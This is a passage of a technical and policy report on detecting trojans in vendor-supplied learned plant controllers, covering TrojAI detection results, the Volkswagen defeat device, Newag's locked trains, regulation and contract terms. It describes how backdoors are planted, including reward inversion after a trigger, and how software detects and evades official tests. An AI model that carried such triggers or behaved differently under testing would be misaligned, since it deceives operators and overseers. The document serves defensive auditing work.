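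Their evidence comes mainly from language models and image classifiers, but the argument about unknown inputs applies at least as strongly to a controller with memory. The argument about developers who know the tests also applies directly to a vendor that supplies its own test bench.

While lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if it were true, a system that performs well could still contain a trojan.

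*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for queries. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it carries fewer risks than stronger access. Black-box access also works for any type of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. For trojans, the experiments on searching for triggers suggest that queries can be enough when the trigger is common or leaks, but that auditors need more access when it is rare and doesn't leak.

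A vendor could hand over the weights of a clean network and install a trojaned one. Comparing the two networks' outputs on recorded plant data wouldn't expose the switch unless the data contained the trigger. To rule this out, the operator would have to read the installed file or build that file from the weights it had inspected.

### What each kind of access lets a tester check

"Access" covers several things that an operator might get separately, and each one exposes a different way of planting a trojan.

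| What the operator gets | What it makes checkable | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Traces in the parameters; neurons that stay off in normal operation; triggers that a search guided by the weights can find | Conditions in the software around the network; trojans designed to leave no trace in the weights |
| Reference models with reliable labels | What is normal for this type of controller; how often a detector misses trojans or raises false alarms | Trojans unlike those in the examples |
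| Training data | Poisoned records; operating conditions that the training never covered | Tampering with the reward, the training tools or the finished weights |
| Training simulator, reward and training code | Rewards or plant behaviour that change under an odd condition; independent retraining for comparison | Changes made after training; lines that the vendor removed before sharing the code |
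| Code around the network | Hard-coded triggers, clock checks and fallback modes; which network the equipment loads | Trojans in the weights |

A tester who has the weights can compute each step of a trigger search directly, whereas B3D has to estimate it from queries. Reese and colleagues call this kind of weight-guided search arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as models grew. It can also produce better evidence than weight analysis, which gives only a probability, because an operator who recovers a working trigger can replay it in front of the vendor.

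The weights also let a tester read the network's internal values as it runs, which Srivastava's formula for estimating risk requires. The TrojAI testers trained simple probes on these values for 40 language models. For the typical trojan, the probe on the best layer distinguished cases where the trojan was active from cases where it wasn't, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. But the training inputs contained the trigger, which an operator doesn't have.

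Reference models are most useful when they were adapted from the same network as the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that trojans were significantly easier to detect in such models because the detector could focus on what had changed. If a vendor adapts one base controller to each site, several customers could compare their copies. This might reveal a trojan added to one copy, but not one in the base controller, since every copy would contain it.

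For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function may reveal more than the training data. In Colorful Memory, the testers planted the trojan by replacing the reward *R* with 1 − *R* once the agent had seen the trigger, so that the agent got more reward for failing than for succeeding. Altering the reward was also enough to plant the trojan in Randomized Lava World. An operator who checked only the recorded sensor readings would have found nothing wrong. The altered reward function could be a few lines of code, which an engineer could read in minutes if the vendor's copy was complete.

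TrojAI's results are weak evidence about the code around the network. The programme excluded trojans built into a model's structure, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the structure with well-known published designs. A plant controller may have no published design to compare it with, and its filters, limits and fallback modes are specific to the vendor. An operator who suspects the vendor but examines only the weights would miss the surrounding code, which is the easiest place to hide a trojan.

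## Hidden functions found in vendor control equipment in the field

The best-documented hidden functions in vendors' control equipment were explicit conditions in ordinary code. Nobody knows how common trojans are in deployed learned controllers, because the TrojAI programme searched only public model repositories. The cases in ordinary code still show what first raised suspicion, whether the approved test had missed the hidden function, what kind of access confirmed it, and how long the whole process took.

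### Volkswagen's diesel engines

For about seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that kept nitrogen oxide emissions low during the official test and let them rise on the road. The test is black-box. The car stands on rollers, a driver follows a published speed profile, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The software's developers therefore knew the test inputs in advance.

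The software reversed the usual trojan pattern by running the dirty mode by default and switching it off when the car appeared to be on the rollers. The harmful behaviour was therefore active in nearly all ordinary driving but in none of the standard tests, so repeating the official cycle would not have revealed it.

Road tests raised the suspicion. In 2013, a team at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars for a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that on the road one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both were Volkswagens, and both met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, from another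 manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit on the road too, so the instruments or the route were unlikely to explain the high readings.

These measurements proved that the cars behaved differently in the two settings, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. Regulators found that the updated cars still exceeded the limit and withheld approval of the next year's models. In September 2015, about two years after the road tests, Volkswagen admitted that the software was designed to detect the test. Black-box measurements and the regulators' leverage were enough to obtain this admission without anyone outside the company needing to publish the code.

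Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) read the code itself and reported in *How They Did It* that the software tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started. It compared this with stored pairs of distance-time curves, each pair enclosing one of the official test cycles. While the car stayed between a pair of curves, the software treated the drive as a test. The researchers then wrote a program to detect this logic automatically and ran it on about 900 firmware images (copies of the software installed in a controller). They found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, covering eight years.

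The remaining images could still contain hidden functions, because the program recognises only designs that people already understand. The same paper describes a second device, in a Fiat Chrysler car, that used a timer instead of a corridor.

A tester could have exposed the corridor without seeing any code by changing the speed profile enough to leave it while keeping the drive equally demanding. Similarly, if a vendor knows the acceptance test, the plant operator should run it a second time with the steps in a different order and at different sizes, and compare the results.

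### Trains that would not start after servicing

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, built eleven Impuls 45WE trains for the Lower Silesian Railways. Each was due for a major overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, SPS, won the contract for about $5.5 million, and Newag's bid was about $750,000 higher. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that in spring 2022, SPS took the first train apart, had its components checked and put it back together according to the manufacturer's manual of some 20,000 pages. The on-board computer indicated that the train was ready, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors.

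SPS then overhauled a second train in the same way, and it would not move either. Another Impuls broke down after servicing at a different workshop, in Szczecin. These repeated failures made a mistake by the SPS workshop seem less likely. When SPS coupled a working train to one of the disabled trains to tow it, the working train stopped as well, and the researchers had not explained this by the time BadCyber wrote about it. Newag told the press that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual did not mention one.

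The failures stood out because they correlated with who had serviced the trains, which had no engineering explanation. An operator with several brands of equipment can also compare them. In *Newag admits*, Woźniak quotes a director of a second railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, who told a parliamentary meeting that the railway ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains.

Apparently, neither approval nor years of passenger service had revealed the locks. According to Woźniak, changing the controller's program would have required full recertification before the trains could legally run, so the versions containing the locks had presumably been through some such process. It is unsurprising that the locks went unnoticed, because they activated under conditions a new train would not have met, such as travelling a million kilometres or spending ten days in a competitor's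 workshop.

### How the researchers read the controller

SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for winning hacking competitions. They began with something close to black-box access, listening to messages on the CAN bus, the cable the train's devices use to communicate. They learned little because they had no documentation of the message formats.

They then tried to copy the program out of the on-board computer. The computer manufacturer's development kit could load new software but not read back the installed software. One of their two spare computers stopped responding when they loaded an older version into it. Eventually they found a debugging interface and downloaded the memory one byte at a time. The processor was a type common in cars, but good analysis tools for it were scarce, so they extended Ghidra, a program that translates machine code into a form people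 can read.

The team's first breakthrough came from comparing memory copies from trains that ran with copies from trains that should have run but did not. They looked for stored values that were set in one group and zero in the other. The work was slow because almost every train had its own software version and set of functions. They could test their guesses at a desk because a computer removed from its train would run briefly, and show whether it was ready to start the inverters, before it detected that the rest of the train was missing.

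SPS was meanwhile about to lose the contract. The night before the railway's representatives were due, the last working spare computer burned out, and the team rebuilt one from two damaged ones. In the morning the train still would not start, until they noticed one more value they had forgotten to change. The train started at 8:42, and the representatives arrived at 9:30.

*Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, a summary by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the analysis had taken two months up to that point. Explaining the failures took many more months. BadCyber describes hundreds of hours spent on code from dozens of trains, and the team presented its findings publicly on 5 December 2023, about twenty months after the first train failed to start.

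The repair shows that an operator can sometimes disable a payload without understanding its trigger. For most trains, the team changed only values in the memory that holds settings and left the certified program unchanged. But those settings also preserved the lock when the power was off, so restarting a train would not have cleared it. A tester who power-cycles a controller between tests could likewise be wrong to assume that each test starts fresh.

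### The conditions in the code

The team found several different locks in different trains:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| At least ten days inside one of several mapped workshop areas | Train will not run |
| A component with a different serial number | Train will not run |
| A million kilometres travelled | Train "breaks down" |
| Day at least 21, month at least 11, year at least 2021 | Computer reports a failed compressor |

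Woźniak describes another, which applied when a train had not moved for more than 21 days.

The researchers recognised the first condition because two numbers in the code, 53.13845 and 17.99011, looked like a latitude and a longitude. The coordinates matched a site in Bydgoszcz belonging to PESA, a rival manufacturer. The code defined seven rectangular areas in all, including one around Newag's own workshop that was active only when a test setting was on, presumably so that somebody could try out the lock.

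The published coordinates show that this trigger would have been hard to hit by chance. The six other rectangles together cover about 0.8 square kilometres, or roughly one part in 390,000 of Poland. A tester who fed the computer random positions in Poland would need about 1.2 million of them for a 95% chance of landing in a rectangle, and would have to hold each for ten days, which adds up to 32,000 years of simulated time. A tester who considered which workshops' repairs would lose the vendor money could have found the lock by simulating a stay at each of a handful of them.

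Considering an attacker's motives greatly narrows the search for triggers. A chemical plant operator could draw up a similar list of possible triggers, such as a competitor's spare part, the end of the service contract, or a third party's maintenance login. This works only if the operator can guess the attacker's interests.

The date condition would have been far easier to find. Its author probably meant "on or after 21 November 2021", when the train was scheduled for servicing. Because the code checked the day, month and year separately, the condition was true on only 21 days a year, from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December. A tester who could set the controller's clock would need to try about 51 random dates from 2022 onwards for a 95% chance of triggering it.

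The lock stayed hidden in service for a year. The train had gone to the workshop early and did not return to traffic until January 2022, so the first date it could fail in service was 21 November 2022, when it was not in maintenance. The mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* says the mechanism broke the compressor, but on BadCyber's account the payload was a false fault report, which kept the train from raising its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead line. A payload like this sends maintenance staff to the wrong part of the machine. Woźniak reports that this train kept its lock because removing it would have meant altering the certified program.

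Some trains could also be unlocked by pressing the right sequence of buttons in the cab. After news outlets reported that SPS had got a train running, an update removed this option, so whoever prepared the update seems to have known about the lock.

In all, the team analysed 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24.

### What Newag replied

Newag denies adding the locks. Woźniak compares the company's explanations, which have changed over time. In December 2023, Newag suggested that competitors had tampered with the software. In April 2024, its spokesperson said that no such function existed in the source code, and also suggested that the hackers had introduced changes that made the trains "go crazy". Yet Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

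A copyright warning on the driver's display is hard to reconcile with outside tampering. The display is a separate system from the controllers that held the locks, yet it apparently showed the warning when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same period as in the lock. Newag cited these warnings as evidence against the hackers, but when Woźniak asked what triggered them, the company answered that it did not know because it was not the author.

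q3k's December 2024 conference talk *We've not been trained for this* reported that train operators had told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. Newag describes its work on the locked trains as "diagnostics, verification, and validation".

According to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*, the company also demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains from service as possibly unsafe, but could not substantiate that claim. Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair* reports that on 19 December 2023 the company published a paper disputing the findings, which it later took off its website. In it, the company argued that neither the workshops nor Dragon Sector had a licence to work on the software.

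Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that the argument led Newag to sue SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for €1.37 million, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. According to q3k, there were also six official investigations by December 2024, two of them criminal. Newag was still pursuing the researchers in court in July 2025.

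The court can decide the copyright case without determining who wrote the locks. Newag argues that the researchers had no right to decompile the program because they changed a stored value and did not repair an error. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine. An operator may therefore face years of dispute over whether it was allowed to read a controller's code, after months spent reading it.

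### Radios in solar inverters

In one train, the researchers found a box labelled as a data converter and connected to a mobile-phone modem. The on-board computer sent the box the status of the lock, and nothing stopped working when the researchers removed it. A much less certain case in the power industry centred on similar hardware.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert a panel's direct current for the grid. Over the preceding nine months, they had also found similar devices in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The fear was that someone could use such a radio to bypass the utility's firewall and reach the equipment.

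Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US Department of Energy acknowledged a general problem with manufacturers failing to document what their products can do, but said an undocumented function may not be malicious. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as a smear. Manufacturers do fit radios for remote monitoring, so finding one doesn't prove a hidden purpose. Proving that would take the radio's firmware or a recording of its traffic, and the report included neither.

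The finding came from taking the equipment apart. Even a thorough electrical test of an inverter's output would have missed an idle radio. A second communication path matters for a learned controller because it could deliver a trigger that never appears among the inputs the operator tests. The report did not include how long the devices had been in service.

### If the condition had been in a network's weights

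Much of Dragon Sector's method would still work on a learned controller. The team could copy its memory, compare a working unit with a locked one and try out changes at a desk. If the lock were stored as a single setting, the comparison might find it, as before.

The lock would be harder to explain if it were in a neural network. The researchers recognised a map coordinate because a programmer had written it into the code as a number. A neural network trained to fail in the same rectangle would contain no such number. The boundary would result from many weights acting together, each of which could also contribute to ordinary control. The program that Contag and colleagues wrote also depends on a recognisable piece of logic. An investigator who could read a trojaned network's weights could analyse them with the imperfect detectors from the TrojAI contests, but would not find a line that compares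 the date with 21 November.

The network could respond to position or date only if it received them as inputs. An operator who sees that a valve controller takes the calendar date as an input can ask why. However, the code around the network may still read the clock directly.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because their effects were conspicuous. Volkswagen's software left a large discrepancy that anyone with portable instruments could measure, and the locked trains stood in a workshop, each incurring more than $1,000 a day in penalties. If the code had instead made the trains use 2% more electricity after an independent overhaul, SPS would have had little reason to hire reverse engineers, and the railway might have blamed poor workmanship. The figure of 24 trains out of 29 can't be used to estimate how much of the manufacturer's remaining fleet is affected, because many of the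 29 came to the researchers' attention by breaking down.

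## What contracts and regulators can require a vendor to provide

Dragon Sector had to extract the trains' code on its own, and the manufacturer then took the group to court. An operator of a learned controller would do better to get access from the vendor, but none of the main rules on industrial AI and control-system security gives operators a right to the weights or the training data. Some give public authorities or assessors part of that access, and several of the rules don't apply yet.

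Three of the rules are EU laws. The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets duties according to risk. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, and the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines. CIP-013 is the mandatory supply-chain security standard for the North American grid, and IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is official guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment.

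| Rule | Applies from | What the operator gets | What others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Instructions for use, including known limitations | Authority: documentation and training data; source code as a last resort |
| AI Act, regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same | The same; an assessor can also get the trained model's parameters as a last resort |
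| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Security instructions and updates | Authority: internal design and development documents |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Instructions; the identity of the installed safety software | Authority: source code or logic of safety software, on a reasoned request |
| CIP-013 | Already in force | Whatever the utility negotiates | Auditor: the utility's own plan and records |
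| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Security documentation, and a certificate if the vendor has one | Certifier: evidence of how the vendor develops its products |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Whatever the operator negotiates | Nothing |

Only the AI Act's rules for regulated products mention a trained model's parameters, and they reserve them for the assessor.

### Which controllers the AI Act covers

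The EU AI Act's main duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III puts safety components in this class if they serve critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list chemical plants.

The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the class further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the operator must be an officially designated "critical entity", and the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost are excluded, and most vendors sell learned controllers for those purposes.

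The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties in July, also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so the vendor largely decides whether its system has one. But under the amendment, a system is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever the vendor calls it.

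The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle whether a controller that moves valves is high-risk. A system that controls traffic lights is high-risk because a malfunction could cause accidents, but a system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand is not, because separate equipment handles the core safety functions. A controller with independent alarms and interlocks, like the one at Yokkaichi, looks more like the forecasting system. This reasoning makes sense for explosions, but it leaves out a payload that wastes steam or wears out a pump without tripping an interlock.

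A controller can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party approval under certain EU laws, such as those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. For these products, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that realistic failure modes can trigger the classification, as can the stated purpose. The amendment moved machinery from this group to a separate regime. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this move takes machinery out of the AI Act's technical obligations. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

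If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk controller before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An operator could therefore buy a controller in 2029 that the high-risk rules don't cover. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining the network counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

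### What high-risk status would give an operator

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation for authorities and assessors that describes the system's design, training and testing. The operator gets instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", give information about the training data.

The EU AI Act also requires resilience against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. A vendor can meet this requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, under conditions set out in that law. The AI Act refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which describes an intruder much better than a vendor that plants a trojan in its own product. For critical infrastructure, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to examine the controller before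 sale.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives the national authorities that enforce product rules full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have not settled the question. The article doesn't mention weights. Authorities must keep what they learn confidential.

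An operator can still use this route indirectly by complaining to the authority, as can anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. An input sequence that reliably makes the controller do something dangerous would be a strong basis for a complaint.

When a regulated product needs an outside assessor, the assessor can demand the trained model and its parameters once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This access could be enough to run the TrojAI detectors, but the assessor is not required to look for trojans.

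The European Union's amendment also strengthened access between companies. A firm that builds another company's model into a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would help a manufacturer that buys in a learned controller for its own equipment. An operator gets a similar right only by becoming a provider, for example by repurposing the controller in a way that makes it high-risk. The original vendor must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the operator also takes on all of a provider's duties, and the vendor can avoid its obligation by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

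### Security rules that were not written for trained models

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to far more controllers than the AI Act's high-risk rules. It will require manufacturers to protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, fix vulnerabilities and keep a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components. Manufacturers don't have to give customers this list. It may also omit the tools used in training, and then a tampered training library like the one Vyas and colleagues demonstrated would not appear on it.

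Part of the law has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours, and must inform affected users. If an intruder used a trojan in a vendor's product and the vendor found out, the operator should hear of it. The details may change. Freshfields (2026) reports that the EU is still negotiating another package on data and cybersecurity, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

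The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to show which software it needs to operate safely, and to record changes to that software. This helps an operator notice an update, but a version number identifies a file only if the vendor reports it honestly.

CIP-013 requires the utility, rather than the vendor, to have a supply-chain risk plan that covers vendors' incident notices, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, remote access, and checks that software is genuine and unaltered. The standard expressly excludes the actual contract terms from enforcement, so a utility can comply without obtaining the access it asked for. It applies only to high- and medium-impact systems, which generally excludes generating plants below 1,500 MW.

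IEC 62443 has separate parts for operators, service providers and product makers. The part on product development requires threat modelling, security testing and control over components from outside suppliers, and a certifier can check that the vendor follows these procedures. Certification provides little assurance about any particular set of weights, because a vendor with an excellent development process can still train on a poisoned simulator if its threat model doesn't include one.

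The guidance closest to the operator's problem comes from CISA and its partners, who advise operators to negotiate for explicit details of AI features, the ability to turn those features off, a software bill of materials, and information on the models' supply chain. Vendors should also disclose any sign that the AI "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action". The agencies don't include weights or training data in this list. They recommend testing on dedicated equipment before production and limiting active control by AI when no human is in the loop. They acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than plants.

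### Taking the controller apart without the vendor's help

EU law protects querying a program more firmly than decompiling it. Under the Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it as the licence allows, and no contract can remove this right. The right covers queries and rollouts on a licensed unit. But it doesn't entitle the user to a second copy for the laboratory or to access to an interface that the vendor has locked.

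The directive allows decompilation, which turns machine code back into a readable form, to make programs work together. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a faulty function. The buyer may do only what the correction requires and must respect any contract terms on how to make it. An operator who merely suspects a trojan has no error to correct yet. Having already provoked harmful behaviour with queries gives the operator a much stronger case for decompiling, although the Newag case shows that a vendor may still dispute what counts as a repair.

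The law has not settled whether a network's weights are a "computer program", since nobody wrote them line by line. If they aren't, trade secret law and the contract matter more. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets anyone who lawfully possesses a product study and disassemble it, unless a valid contract forbids it.

In the United States, a contract can forbid reverse engineering that the law otherwise allows. Federal trade secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the access controls on software, but it has an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. The Library of Congress renewed that exemption for three years in October 2024. But in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering. An American operator therefore needs to get such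 a ban removed before signing, or at least add an exception for investigating dangerous behaviour.

### What each contract term changes

An offline copy of the controller with no limit on queries helps a random search the most. A live controller that acts every fifteen minutes would take nearly 14 years to answer the 480,000 queries needed for the four-sensor trigger, even if the operator could choose every reading. An offline copy could answer them in eight minutes. The copy should run on the operator's own disconnected computer, because a vendor that hosts it can watch the queries or answer them with a different model.

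State reset makes long sequences faster to test. Testing fifty ten-minute endings to a two-hour start-up takes about ten simulated hours if the operator runs the start-up once and restores the saved state before each ending, compared with 108 if the start-up is repeated every time. The contract should require the saved state to include timers, random-number generators and anything else that affects the controller's commands. The operator can check this by restoring a state, repeating the same inputs and comparing the commands bit for bit.

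Unrounded outputs make leakage easier to measure. A 32-bit floating-point number can resolve roughly 0.00001% of a valve's travel, which is far finer than one step of a 12-bit command. Unrounded outputs also make it easier to rebuild the network, which is one reason a vendor might refuse to provide them.

Connecting the controller to the operator's own simulator takes control of the test conditions away from the vendor. The contract should require the actual field software, compiled for the simulator, instead of a simplified model. It should also require that the operator can set every outside input, including the clock, location, serial numbers and configuration values. The operator could then find a date condition like the one in the Polish trains by stepping the clock through a few years. If the software reads the computer's clock directly, the operator can't be sure that the tests covered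 date conditions.

If the vendor shows the weights to an independent laboratory, the laboratory can use the detectors from the TrojAI contests. Those detectors need example controllers from the same source as the suspect one, labelled as clean or trojaned. The contract could require the vendor to train about fifty, half of them with trojans that the laboratory specifies. If someone has tampered with the vendor's training tools, the supposedly clean examples may also contain the hidden trojan, so the laboratory should train a few with its own tools for comparison.

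With escrow, a third party holds the weights, code and training records and releases them after an agreed event, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or an unexplained failure. Escrow alone detects nothing, but it could spare the operator months of extracting code after an incident. When the deposit arrives, the escrow agent needs to rebuild the installed file from it. Otherwise nobody will know until an emergency whether the deposit is complete or belongs to the right controller.

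Training records should include the reward function, the simulator, the data, the code and the random seeds. If a laboratory reruns the training and gets exactly the same weights, it knows the records are complete and nobody edited the weights afterwards. Any trojan in the network must then come from something in the records. Exact repetition is difficult on graphics cards, which can add numbers in a different order each time and so produce small differences that grow during training. A vendor can avoid this for a small controller by using deterministic settings, which make training somewhat slower.

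Earlier tests may not hold for an updated controller, so the operator needs notice of updates, enough time to repeat its tests, and the right to stay on the old version. The laboratory also needs to inspect both versions' weights. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deliver security fixes separately from functional changes where technically feasible, so an operator could install an urgent fix without also accepting a retrained controller.

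### Checking that the installed controller is the inspected one

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. The laboratory hashes the file it inspected, and the operator hashes the file installed in the plant and compares the two hashes. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) notes that this comparison requires direct access to the model, which embedded devices often don't allow. The operator can't rely on a hash reported by the unit itself, because tampered software can report the original hash. The file can also differ without tampering if the vendor compiles the same weights for different hardware, so the laboratory should inspect the exact file that goes into the unit.

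Hardware attestation uses a security chip to record and report what software a unit loaded. As the unit starts, each stage of the software hashes the next stage and records the result in the chip. The operator sends a random number, and the chip returns the recorded hashes and that number, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents a tampered unit from replaying an old answer. The hashes must cover the weights and the surrounding code as well as the operating system, and they don't reveal changes made in memory after start-up. If the vendor is the suspect, the signing key should come from the chip's manufacturer, because a vendor with a copy of the key can sign false hashes.

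An operator who can only send queries can use inputs chosen to expose changes in the weights. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, look for inputs *x* that maximise

*S*(*x*) = ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²

where *f* is the network's output and *W* its weights. *S* is large when small changes in the weights cause large changes in the output. The search starts from an ordinary input and alters it step by step to raise *S*, while keeping it within the permitted range and close to the original.

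The two-neuron valve controller from the section on rebuilding networks shows why the choice of input matters:

*u* = 0.1 + 0.3 · ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.2 · ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.1)

Suppose someone changes the 0.3 to 0.31. With readings of 0.2 and 0.4, both neurons are off and the command stays at 0.1. With both readings at 1, the first neuron outputs 2, so the command rises from 0.70 to 0.72. But the second neuron is off, so this query would miss a change to the 0.2. With readings of 1 and 0, both neurons are on, and one query can reveal either change. He et al. therefore generate many candidate queries and pick a few that together switch on as many neurons as possible.

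Checking an image classifier with specially chosen images reportedly detected more than 99.95% of attacks in fewer than ten queries, using only the labels the classifier returned. For a trojan in a face-recognition network, one query missed the change 5.93% of the time and two missed it 0.22% of the time. Reaching a miss rate of one in 10,000 took three of these images, compared with 38 ordinary photographs. When the classifier returned probabilities to one decimal place instead of only labels, the miss rate for a single query fell to 0.21%. The method should work well on a controller with a precise numerical output, but nobody appears to have tested it on one.

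The number of queries needed to detect a change in the weights depends on how often the change alters an answer. Le Merrer and Trédan calculate it with the same miss-probability formula that applies to a random trigger search. Reaching 99% confidence takes seven queries if each has an independent 50% chance of exposing the change, and 459 if the chance is 1%.

Whoever generates the queries and records the correct answers needs a trusted copy of the controller. The laboratory that inspected the weights can do both and give the operator only the queries and answers, so the operator never has to see the weights. For a controller with memory, each query is a scripted sequence that starts from a known state. The operator should run these checks with the valves under manual control.

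He et al. say that false alarms can't happen, because a network always gives the same answer to the same input. This holds on identical hardware, but *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl et al., 2021) points out that different compilers and processors round numbers differently, so the tester should ignore differences below a set threshold. In the paper's experiments, attacks changed the output far more than rounding did.

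A pass is weaker evidence than a matching hash. Docena and colleagues acknowledge that a pass can't fully guarantee the network's integrity, and they assume that the attacker adds no neurons or layers. A vendor could still pass after adding neurons that stay off for every query in the fingerprint, or after adding a condition to the code around the network. Because all the attacks they knew of changed the last layer, He and colleagues measured sensitivity only to that layer's weights. The method is therefore best at catching an intruder who retrained or edited the network. The operator has to keep the queries secret from anyone who might prepare a unit to answer them.

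An operator with an offline copy can also feed it the readings that the installed controller received and compare the two controllers' commands. CISA already recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components. If the log includes every input and the controller's starting state, the commands should agree except for rounding, and a difference would show that the installed controller is not the same as the copy. This check detects a substituted controller only after its behaviour has changed, but the operator does not need to know the trigger.

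### Vendors' objections and how to meet them

Vendors have good reasons to protect their weights, which may have taken years of engineering to produce, but an operator with only query access may still be able to rebuild the network. Carlini and colleagues rebuilt a small network with ten inputs in 66,000 queries, far fewer than the 480,000 needed to search for the four-sensor trigger. A query limit low enough to prevent rebuilding would therefore rule out many useful searches. The contract has to protect the weights instead, for example by allowing the operator to rebuild the network only for safety testing and forbidding it to sell or share the result.

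Inspection at the vendor's site can protect the weights from copying. The laboratory brings its detectors, runs them on an isolated computer and takes away only the scores and any triggers it finds. The laboratory should control the computer, because a vendor that controls it could substitute a different file. On-site inspection also addresses the concern that training records may contain other customers' plant data.

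Security is a more serious objection, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen and used to find adversarial examples or an existing trigger. A vendor can reasonably insist that the tester keep the weights on a disconnected machine, limit access to named staff and delete its copy after the test. Keeping the weights secret does not, however, protect the operator from the vendor itself.

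Vendors also worry about liability. If trojans are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms, and a leaked accusation could ruin a product. The contract can treat a detector's score as a reason for further tests and let the operator reject the controller only after a repeatable demonstration of harm. It should also define the conditions in which the controller must behave safely, so that a failure on impossible sensor readings doesn't lead to a claim. Those conditions must include unusual but possible states, such as a cold start with a failed sensor, because a trojan is most likely to use such states as triggers.

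The EU's new product liability rules cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026 and let courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. But only individuals can claim under them, and they exclude damage to property used exclusively for business. A plant owner therefore can't rely on these rules and needs a contract that specifies who pays for a damaged compressor and who has to hand over the records.

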